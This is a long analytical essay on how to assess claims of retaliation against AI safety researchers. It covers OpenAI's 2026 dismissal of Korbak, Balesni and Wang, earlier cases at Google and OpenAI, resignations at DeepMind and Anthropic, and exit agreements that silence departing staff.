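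Something similar happened on a smaller scale in October 2026, when Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees after the company dismissed them. They asked OpenAI to bring in outside safety auditors as it had promised, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field. One of OpenAI's research leaders told staff that the company "strongly agreed". Zvi welcomed this, but pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

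The company's later actions are better evidence of whether it agreed with its former researchers. In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. Under agreements OpenAI signed in November, Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI gives something up by allowing this, but thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because OpenAI decides what access each evaluation needs. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so the access it grants in the second will be a fairer test.

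## Investigations and dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and the following week one of its research leaders told staff that the company strongly agreed with them. A company that accepts a safety argument may still punish the people who made it, or it may have a good reason to dismiss them. Outsiders need evidence of the company's motive to tell which happened, and most of that evidence stays in the company's files.

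### What counts as retaliation, and how common it is

Dismissal is the most visible form of retaliation. An employer can also retaliate by giving an employee a bad performance review, watching her more closely, leaving her out of meetings, refusing her a promotion, or transferring or demoting her. After she leaves, it can discourage other companies from hiring her. US courts hearing discrimination cases ask whether the treatment might have deterred a reasonable worker from complaining. By that standard, a sarcastic remark from the head of research would not count, but moving an employee to a job without access to new models probably would, even at the same pay.

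In surveys, the share of people who say they suffered retaliation for reporting wrongdoing ranges from about a fifth to more than three quarters. In a study of more than 7,000 Australian public servants, published in 2008, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had then treated them badly. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed the federal workforce in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of the people who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association for compliance professionals, found retaliation rates of 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020 among US employees who had reported misconduct.

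All of these surveys relied on employees' own judgement that someone had retaliated, and none could check the employer's motive. They also asked about different things. The American board counted threats, for instance, and the Australian figure includes bad treatment by colleagues. The jump in the Initiative's figure over three years is hard to explain by a change in employers alone, so 79% is probably safer to treat as an upper figure than as a typical one.

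Studies of known whistleblowers find much worse treatment. About two thirds of the people in Rothschild and Miethe's American study lost their jobs or had to retire, but people often become known as whistleblowers because things went badly for them. Among callers to the British advice line who had already raised a concern, 8% reported being dismissed after their first attempt.

None of these figures gives a rate for AI developers. An accountant may report wrongdoing once in a career, but safety staff raise concerns as part of their ordinary work, and one of them might object to something every week.

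### How to test a claim of retaliation

Laws differ, but someone who claims retaliation usually has to show four things:

1. She raised a concern of a kind that the law protects.
2. The people who acted against her knew about it.
3. They did her real harm.
4. They did it because of the concern.

Messages and personnel files can often settle the second and third points, but the fourth depends on what somebody was thinking. The employer normally offers an innocent reason for what it did, and the employee tries to show that this reason is a pretext, not the real one.

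An employer can also have two motives at once. Suppose Dana copied test results to her own laptop, against the rules. Her colleagues get a warning for this, but the head of research is tired of her objections and dismisses her. Although she broke the rule, this is retaliation, because without her objections she would have kept her job. Now suppose he dismisses everyone who copies results, and was merely pleased that it was Dana. She would lose under laws that forbid only harm that would not have happened without her objections, but she might have a case under laws that require only that her objections contributed to the decision.

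Courts and investigators look for several signs of pretext:

- Timing: the harm came soon after the concern.
- Shifting or unwritten reasons: the employer changed its explanation, or would not put one on paper.
- Unequal treatment: other people did the same thing and kept their jobs.
- Skipped procedure: the employer ignored its own rules, for example by not letting the employee answer the allegation.

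The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for most employees. If a safety researcher objects to something every week, she will have raised a concern within days of being dismissed, whatever the reason for the dismissal. A bad review straight after a particular objection, following years of good reviews, would be stronger evidence.

How strongly the lack of a written reason suggests retaliation depends on how often employers also avoid giving one in honest dismissals. Suppose a colleague of Dana's initially thinks there is a one in three chance that her dismissal was retaliation. He guesses that employers avoid written reasons in 80% of retaliatory dismissals and in 50% of honest ones, because their lawyers advise them to write down as little as possible. If he then learns that Dana got no written reason, he should raise his estimate only to 44%. If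 employers avoided written reasons in just 10% of honest dismissals, he should raise it to 80%.

Unequal treatment is usually the best evidence because it directly tests the employer's explanation. It is also the hardest for outsiders to find, since companies rarely disclose how they treated others who broke the same rule.

### The work of the three researchers

Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on why developers should preserve the chain of thought. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why monitorability dropped in Astra-class models, and Balesni tested whether models acted against their makers' intentions. Wang co-led the programme that builds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to Korbak and colleagues, she also coined the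 term "pacing", which the "Pacing the Frontier" letter made popular. They say 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter.

All three were blunt in public. In posts that Zvi collected, Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

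In the summer of 2026, two of their disputes with colleagues involved the same outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt had drafted the proposal against opaque model designs that Balesni posted in Slack. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote their own version in August, and Balesni shared it with Greenblatt. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing it, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished.

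Greenblatt had also publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry by METR after the argument between Korbak and Mia Glaese over how much METR should see. OpenAI then put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

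The inquiry embarrassed OpenAI but was also useful to it. When members of Congress asked about the breach, the company pointed them to the METR and Redwood assessments, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. In a statement on 2 September, Casar, a Texas Democrat, said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Korbak had already made a similar complaint inside the company.

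### The leak investigation

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak.

The security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni's account in Hindustan Times, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR, which has since hired him, said it takes confidentiality seriously.

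A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety met him and said the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. His post appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

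Each of them describes a different explanation:

| | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, and disappearing messages | He had permission, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The same |
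| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

On 8 October the three published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being The Information's source and argued that they had no motive, because the article had damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. Nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, they wrote, so they had had no chance to answer it.

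OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces in full. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. They said the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

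### Applying the test to OpenAI

The three researchers had clearly raised safety concerns, but the law may not protect all of those concerns. A warning that a company is misleading regulators is more likely to qualify for protection than a proposal about how to design models. OpenAI's leaders knew about the concerns, since Balesni had raised his with a board member, a senior executive and a Slack channel that included Pachocki. Losing their jobs also harmed the researchers, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI dismissed them because of what they had said.

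Korbak wrote that OpenAI fired him because he had been warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

The timing fits OpenAI's account at least as well as theirs. They had been outspoken for months without losing their jobs, and the dismissals came a month after the leak. In November, in a remark quoted by thezvi, Balesni added that in his last week at OpenAI he had objected to the company's bargaining with outside auditors over small improvements in access, when Sam Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. The company had apparently already examined his phone when he objected, so the objection cannot explain why the investigation began, though it could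 have influenced its outcome.

OpenAI's reasons are harder to assess because it gave few details. In its first statement, it accused the three of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, it then mentioned a further breach of trust, then repeated violations, and later a "pattern of misconduct". These descriptions became more serious but no more specific, though they do not contradict each other.

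Wang's case is the exception. If OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, it is strange that a spokeswoman later said the access itself was not a problem. The company may have objected to what Wang did with something she read there, though she says she did not share the email's contents with anyone.

On 8 October, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR and had given no other reason. He and Balesni later told the Journal that OpenAI had cited their disappearing messages. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI was objecting to those messages. But the three researchers did not mention Signal in their letter, so its readers could not know that part of the dispute was about messages nobody could recover. OpenAI may have been referring partly to these messages when it described a breach that went beyond the letter.

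Wiblin argues that the justifications looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same moment. The differences do not prove much, because investigators looking for a leak may find that three people broke three different rules, and simultaneous meetings keep one person from warning the others. It is more worrying that OpenAI started the investigation to find The Information's source, yet in its October statement it did not accuse any of the three of being that source.

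We know least about whether OpenAI treated its staff unequally. If others used Signal with auditors and kept their jobs, the company's explanation would look much worse. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as good practice, which makes it likely that some of his former colleagues used them too. Nobody has published the evidence that would settle this. We also don't know whether OpenAI dismissed anyone else its investigators questioned.

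OpenAI investigated and interviewed the people it suspected before it acted. However, the three say they received nothing in writing, and that the company never asked them about the memo in the rumours. It is hard to blame the company for not asking unless the memo was part of the case against them, in which case OpenAI decided without hearing their answer.

### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI had good reason to take leaks seriously, because someone had apparently revealed details of an unreleased design to a news site, and rivals could have used them. In late September its security staff also found a recording device hidden in a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with an eavesdropping offence, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. The case has no known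 connection with the three researchers, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that Alfozan had improperly accessed its source code or models. But the discovery probably made executives less patient with employees whose messages to an outsider had vanished.

Disappearing messages are also a problem for an employer. They can protect a user whose phone is stolen, but they also prevent an investigator from clearing an innocent person. OpenAI's designs are among its most valuable secrets, and it could reasonably want a record of what its staff told someone outside the company. It could have got one simply by requiring staff to use its own Slack with METR, as Korbak already did for some messages. The three say that the rules were unclear and that OpenAI was still writing them during the Hugging Face investigation.

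OpenAI's earlier tolerance is probably the best evidence in its favour. Korbak argued for giving METR more access, and the company then made him its technical contact with METR. In September Sam Altman publicly endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, which gave the company less reason to punish Wang for supporting it. Hundreds of other OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and there is no sign of a wider purge. The company's November agreements with four evaluators, including METR, also count partly against the fear that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR.

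OpenAI could still have retaliated. A company may tolerate criticism in public posts but not in front of an auditor who can publish what he finds. Executives may also have put up with the three until the leak gave them a reason to stop. That would resemble the first version of Dana's laptop, in which she really did break a rule but was punished more harshly because of her objections.

Balesni has suggested another possibility, writing that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". In that case, OpenAI would have treated the three unfairly without retaliating against them. Frightened security staff could have mistaken ordinary contact with auditors for leaking, and executives could have believed them. To outsiders, this would look almost the same as retaliation, and it might frighten the remaining staff just as much.

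OpenAI could answer some of these questions without revealing secrets. It could publish its rule on messaging apps as it stood in August and say how many people it disciplined under it. On 29 October, Casar and nineteen other House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the deadline for a reply as 13 November. A full reply might not settle what the executives were thinking, but it would help show whether they treated these three differently from others.

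### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they worked with outside academics on a paper about the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from training data. That November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues to complain about how the company treated women and minorities.

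In early December, Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that her email to colleagues was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Google's description is harder to defend because she had proposed discussing a departure date and Google chose that same day, though an employer that accepts an offer to leave can sometimes fairly call it a resignation.

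Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that Gebru's team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that authors gave a day's notice or less for just under half of reviewed papers. If that is right, it is good evidence that Google enforced the deadline unequally. It has no bearing on Dean's criticism of the paper's quality, though such criticism would normally be a reason to ask for changes.

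Google had also changed how it reviewed research like theirs. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had added a review of "sensitive topics" that year, which required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as analyzing faces or sorting people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, managers asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively. Unlike a routine check for trade secrets, a review that asks for a kinder tone makes it harder for an ethics team to do its job. It also gives managers a rule that the team's members are more likely than other researchers to break.

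Mitchell defended Gebru in public and looked for evidence that Google had discriminated against her. In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of her account, saying that she had copied thousands of files to outside accounts. Axios reported that she had used software to search her messages for examples of Gebru's mistreatment. Google dismissed Mitchell about a month later for breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data.

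If both accounts are accurate, she may have broken the rules while trying to document retaliation against a colleague. A company has to protect its other employees' private data regardless of why someone copies it. But staff who suspect discrimination cannot easily prove it without collecting messages from an archive the company controls. A fair investigator would ask which files she took, whether she needed them, and whether Google had dismissed others for copying similar ones, but none of this information is public.

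Google conceded more about Gebru's departure than OpenAI has about its own dismissals. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her exit had led some employees to question their place at the company. On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google told staff that it would change how it handled some departures. These concessions suggest that Google saw faults in its procedure, but it did not accept that it had retaliated against either woman.

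### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to him, human resources had already given him an official warning for sharing his memo on the company's weak security with the board, and had called his worry about Chinese spying racist and unconstructive. He also says that before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and about the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company. Zvi relays this account in *OpenAI #8*.

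The main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers. He says that such sharing was normal and that he considered the document harmless. A company that regards a leak as serious would not normally wait half a year to act, but OpenAI may have found out about it late.

Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning" (*OpenAI #8*). If someone in authority did say this, the alleged leak alone would have led only to a warning, and his report to the board made the difference. That would satisfy even the stricter standard of causation. Punishing him for that report would be odd, since OpenAI's directors were supposed to supervise its executives and could hardly do so without hearing about security failures.

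The evidence for this remark comes from Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI has not published a record of the conversation. The company rejects his explanation. A spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security.

Zvi suggests that this case may have affected the later one. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him clearly which action got him dismissed, and this made the company look worse. A company that learned from the experience might say less next time, whether or not it had a good reason for the dismissal. So the company's silence in 2026 is weaker evidence of pretext than it might seem.

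### Why the stated reason is so often about information

Google and OpenAI cited the handling of information when they dismissed Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Google called Gebru's departure a resignation and criticised her email to colleagues, though the dispute had started over what she could publish.

The link between safety work and dismissals for leaks may partly reflect the work itself. Safety researchers need access to unreleased models and often need advice from outside experts, so they have more opportunities than most employees to reveal a secret by accident, and some surely do. People who have never criticised anything are also dismissed for leaks, but newspapers seldom report those cases, which makes the link look stronger than it is.

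Rules on information are also easy to use against a chosen person. If 80 out of 100 researchers have at some time used an unapproved app, forwarded a document too widely or kept access they no longer needed, a manager who wants to get rid of one critic has an 80% chance of finding a real breach by searching her phone and email thoroughly. We would learn very little from the breach about why he searched, so it matters how investigators choose their suspects. In 2026, investigators were looking for the source of a particular leak and believed Greenblatt was involved, so they had a reason to question people who talked to him. They would have had a much weaker reason if they had started with a list of critics.

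Secrecy also lets an employer make an accusation that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled information, but it may be unable to describe that information without revealing it again. The researchers cannot publish their exchanges with Greenblatt to show that the exchanges were harmless, and some of the messages no longer exist.

Clear rules would make these disputes easier to judge. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to say how employees may work with outside safety groups. The rules could name the apps staff may use, the subjects that need permission, and who can give it. Employees would then have little excuse for breaking them, and a company would find it harder to justify dismissing someone who had followed them.

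## Resignations, and the contracts that keep them quiet

An employee who resigns, unlike one who is dismissed, can choose when to leave and explain why in her own words, so when safety staff resign, outsiders tend to assume that the company ignored their warnings. That is sometimes true, but researchers also leave for better jobs or because they are tired. Some of those with the most to say have signed contracts that forbid them to discuss it.

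Suppose Dana resigns a month after the launch she wanted to delay. If she leaves without comment, we learn only that she wanted to leave. If she writes that AI companies are all moving too fast, we learn her view of the industry, which the head of research may share. If she writes that she sent him her results on 3 March, asked for three more weeks and never got a reply, she has made a claim about their dialogue that anyone with access to the company's messages could check.

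Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that a researcher means what she says, but weaker evidence if a rival has offered her more money. It does not show that her tests were right, or that the head of research had no good answer.

### People who say their company did not listen

Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over the Pentagon agreement, and his *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is the most detailed published account of trying to change a decision from inside. He says his campaign began in January, when US immigration officers killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. In February he emailed Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud to object, and none of them replied. He soon extended his campaign to military contracts, because the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept deals without limits on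 autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Turner guessed that Google could withstand losing 100 ordinary engineers but not a few famous ones. So he focused on Jeff Dean, by then the company's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any deal without limits. Dean did sign a court brief backing Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon after refusing its terms. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures on that brief made some officials more wary of relying on Google.

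Turner's 25-page proposal would have required human control over each use of force and barred Google's AI from profiling people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member body, with two seats for Google Cloud, would have reviewed contracts and could have delayed them by no more than 10 days. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they did not answer his first message. After a reminder, one of them passed him to subordinates, who liked the proposal but told him he would hear nothing for months.

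He then wrote to the senior staff again. He said it was fine if they thought Hassabis should not look at the proposal a second time, but he wanted them to decide either way. They didn't reply. Google signed the agreement in late April, and Turner found out from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m.

That last request makes his case stronger than most, because he was no longer asking anyone to agree with him and a busy executive could have answered in one line. But Turner leaves out what people told him in private, and warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions. Some of his conclusions also go further than his evidence. For example, he believes Dean never threatened to resign, partly because the contract contains no binding limits, but Google could have heard such a threat and signed anyway.

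Google's leaders have defended the policy. In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous, that AI companies need to work with governments, and that the benefits of any project must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, so Turner considers that wording worthless. In February, Google had withdrawn from a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, which suggests that its reviewers can sometimes stop a project. These points don't explain why nobody answered Turner about the proposal.

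Money was probably not his motive. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay in July 2026.

Two of his colleagues in London resigned over military work that October. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for classified settings, and that the company seemed to have little ability to see how the Pentagon used its models. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military and to the race to build general-purpose AI. Better dialogue might not have kept her, since she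 opposed what the company had decided to do.

Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google told the BBC it reviews government contracts against its AI principles, gives employees dedicated channels for raising concerns, and forbids retaliation. Liguori told the BBC that people at the company were scared of retaliation and that "you feel you are being watched", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*. Both statements can be accurate, because the channels don't protect employees who distrust them too much to use them.

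Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising. She wrote in a New York Times guest essay that she had resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that a business built on people's private conversations would eventually have reasons to manipulate those people, and thought OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Hitzig expected the company to keep those promises at first but doubted they would last under commercial pressure. She described a gradual loss of confidence more than a particular warning that someone had ignored, so we learn less from her essay than from Turner's about whether anyone answered the writer's concerns.

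### People who object to the whole industry's pace

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not properly absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, but that Anthropic's staff understood the danger and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

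Coxon did not complain that Anthropic had ignored him, and two colleagues there publicly backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. Nolan quotes no official reply from Anthropic to Coxon, though she reports that executives at both companies deny any inherent conflict between making models safer and making them more powerful. Researchers can talk freely with colleagues who share their fears and still conclude that they should not help build the technology.

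A few days later, two members of Google DeepMind's safety staff announced that they had left. Bilal Chughtai wrote that AI was improving faster than researchers were learning to align it with what people want, and called on companies to slow down together and be more open. He planned to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks. Josh Engels said he had enjoyed his job at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He moved to METR because he thought there was a real chance of AI causing serious harm within five years. *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises both statements and does not report either man accusing Google of dismissing a warning from him.

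Google therefore had little to deny. That same month Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, said he supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Staff who resign over the industry's pace may be closer to their leaders' stated views than those who resign over a contract, and resignations over pace are weak evidence that dialogue has failed. They do show that some well-informed people no longer think working inside a developer is the best way to make AI safer.

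### Rivals, money and rest

Anthropic began with people who left OpenAI. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving along with several colleagues. OpenAI said the group expected their new project to probably focus more on research than on products, and it wished them well. Amodei later denied that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

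That sounds like someone who no longer expected to win by talking. But he was also founding a rival company, and his shares would become very valuable if it succeeded. Anthropic's planned share sale in 2026 could value it at close to $2 trillion, according to Nolan. Nobody could have counted on that in 2020, and a founder can both believe in his plan and hope to get rich from it.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation is hard to classify. He led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and left in February 2026, in the same week as Hitzig. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers publicly quit that week. In an open letter, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises, and that he had seen how hard it was for people, including those at Anthropic, to act on their values. He also wanted to write and perhaps study poetry.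 Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety. His letter criticizes the company but doesn't describe a warning or what happened to it. People could quote the letter selectively, either as evidence against Anthropic or to play down his criticism.

When we have no statement from someone who leaves, it is easy to supply a motive ourselves. Turner had blamed Dean for staying at Google despite his pledge. Three weeks after Turner's essay appeared, news broke that Dean was leaving, minutes after Google announced that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes troubles in the division that had nothing to do with the Pentagon, and several other prominent researchers left at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show that Turner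 persuaded Dean to leave.

### Fourteen departures from a group of thirty

When many people leave a safety team, it can seem unnecessary to ask why each one left. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term AGI safety had gone. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo had resigned that April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. A spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about risks crucial, but the reply as Goldman reports it did not address his figures.

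Suppose that in an ordinary period of that length each person has a 10% chance of leaving, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. We would then expect three of the 30 to go. There are about 145 million ways to choose 14 people out of 30, so the chance of exactly 14 departures is

145,422,675 × 0.1¹⁴ × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.00000027.

The chances of 15, 16 and so on up to 30 add up to about 0.0000003, or one in 3.3 million, so on these assumptions luck is not a plausible explanation.

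The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is an assumption. If the normal loss were 20%, the chance of at least 14 departures would be one in 1,100. At 30%, a high but not absurd rate for people rivals are eager to hire, it would be one in 25.

The assumption that people decide independently does even more to make the result look extreme. Colleagues leave together because they follow a manager they admire, or because each departure makes the job less pleasant for the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an upheaval in which each member of the group has a 50% chance of leaving, and that without one each has a chance of about 5.6%. The average loss is still 10%, but the chance of at least 14 departures is now about 7%.

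In the nine months before Kokotajlo gave his figures, OpenAI's safety staff had been through just such an upheaval: the board crisis, the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and the end of their Superalignment team. So the calculation only confirms that something happened to the group. It doesn't show whether people left because leadership ignored them, because their team no longer existed, or because other companies made them good offers while they were unsettled.

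Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" without coordinating. He said the company was paying less attention to long-term safety, and that its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research it published. But he said he could not speak to everyone's reasons for resigning, and at least one person on Goldman's list of leavers had publicly given a different reason. John Schulman, who had taken over alignment research, moved to Anthropic that August. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

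Schulman may have been polite, but we would have to ask the other 13 before counting each of their departures as a complaint. It would also help to know how many of OpenAI's other researchers left over the same months. If half of them had left too, the cause would probably be something that affected the whole company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

We might not have got honest answers from those 13 people, at least before the end of May 2024. Until then, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Unlike a duty to keep secrets, such a clause can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. OpenAI's agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed.

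Employers often offer departing staff extra money for a promise to keep quiet, and someone who refuses is no worse off. Under OpenAI's documents, those who refused could instead lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. After several years, that stake could be worth more than everything else an employee owned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, believing he would lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

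Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever's departure became public. The next day, Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it. He said he had not known about the provision and called this one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed while running the company. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity and bore Altman's signature. The signature means that he had approved the powers on which the threat depended, but it doesn't prove that he knew about them, because a chief executive can sign a long document without reading every clause.

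OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but this is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a company doesn't need to carry out its threat if nearly everyone signs.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Such mutual promises can be reasonable when a company and an employee want to settle a dispute. Former employees still had to protect trade secrets.

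The clause may have kept William Saunders from criticising the company at first. He resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024 and, when asked why, said "no comment". Anyone counting public complaints in March would have recorded him as having none. By August he was criticising it openly, and he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California state senator that the company's objections to an AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith". He may simply have changed his mind about speaking.

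An example shows how large that error can be. Suppose ten people leave Dana's company, and six of them think leadership ignored their warnings. Without a contract, three of the six would say so publicly. But the company gets all ten to sign, and only one of the three is willing to risk the money. Outsiders hear one complaint, and if they assume, correctly for ordinary companies, that about half of unhappy leavers speak up, they will estimate that two people were unhappy when there were six. Outsiders who know about the clause can allow for it, but OpenAI's agreement also required people to keep the clause secret.

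### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind's London office in autumn 2026. Kirsch had signed a confidentiality agreement in 2024 that, in his words, "forbids any criticism forever". He said it made no exception for protected disclosures. In September 2026 he objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure and, by his account, nothing changed. He resigned in October.

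The clause became widely known on 21 October, when Liguori criticised Google to the BBC and said she was in principle not allowed to do so for the rest of her life. Kirsch posted the wording on X the same day. Some of their former colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The article takes much of its account from the Washington Post.

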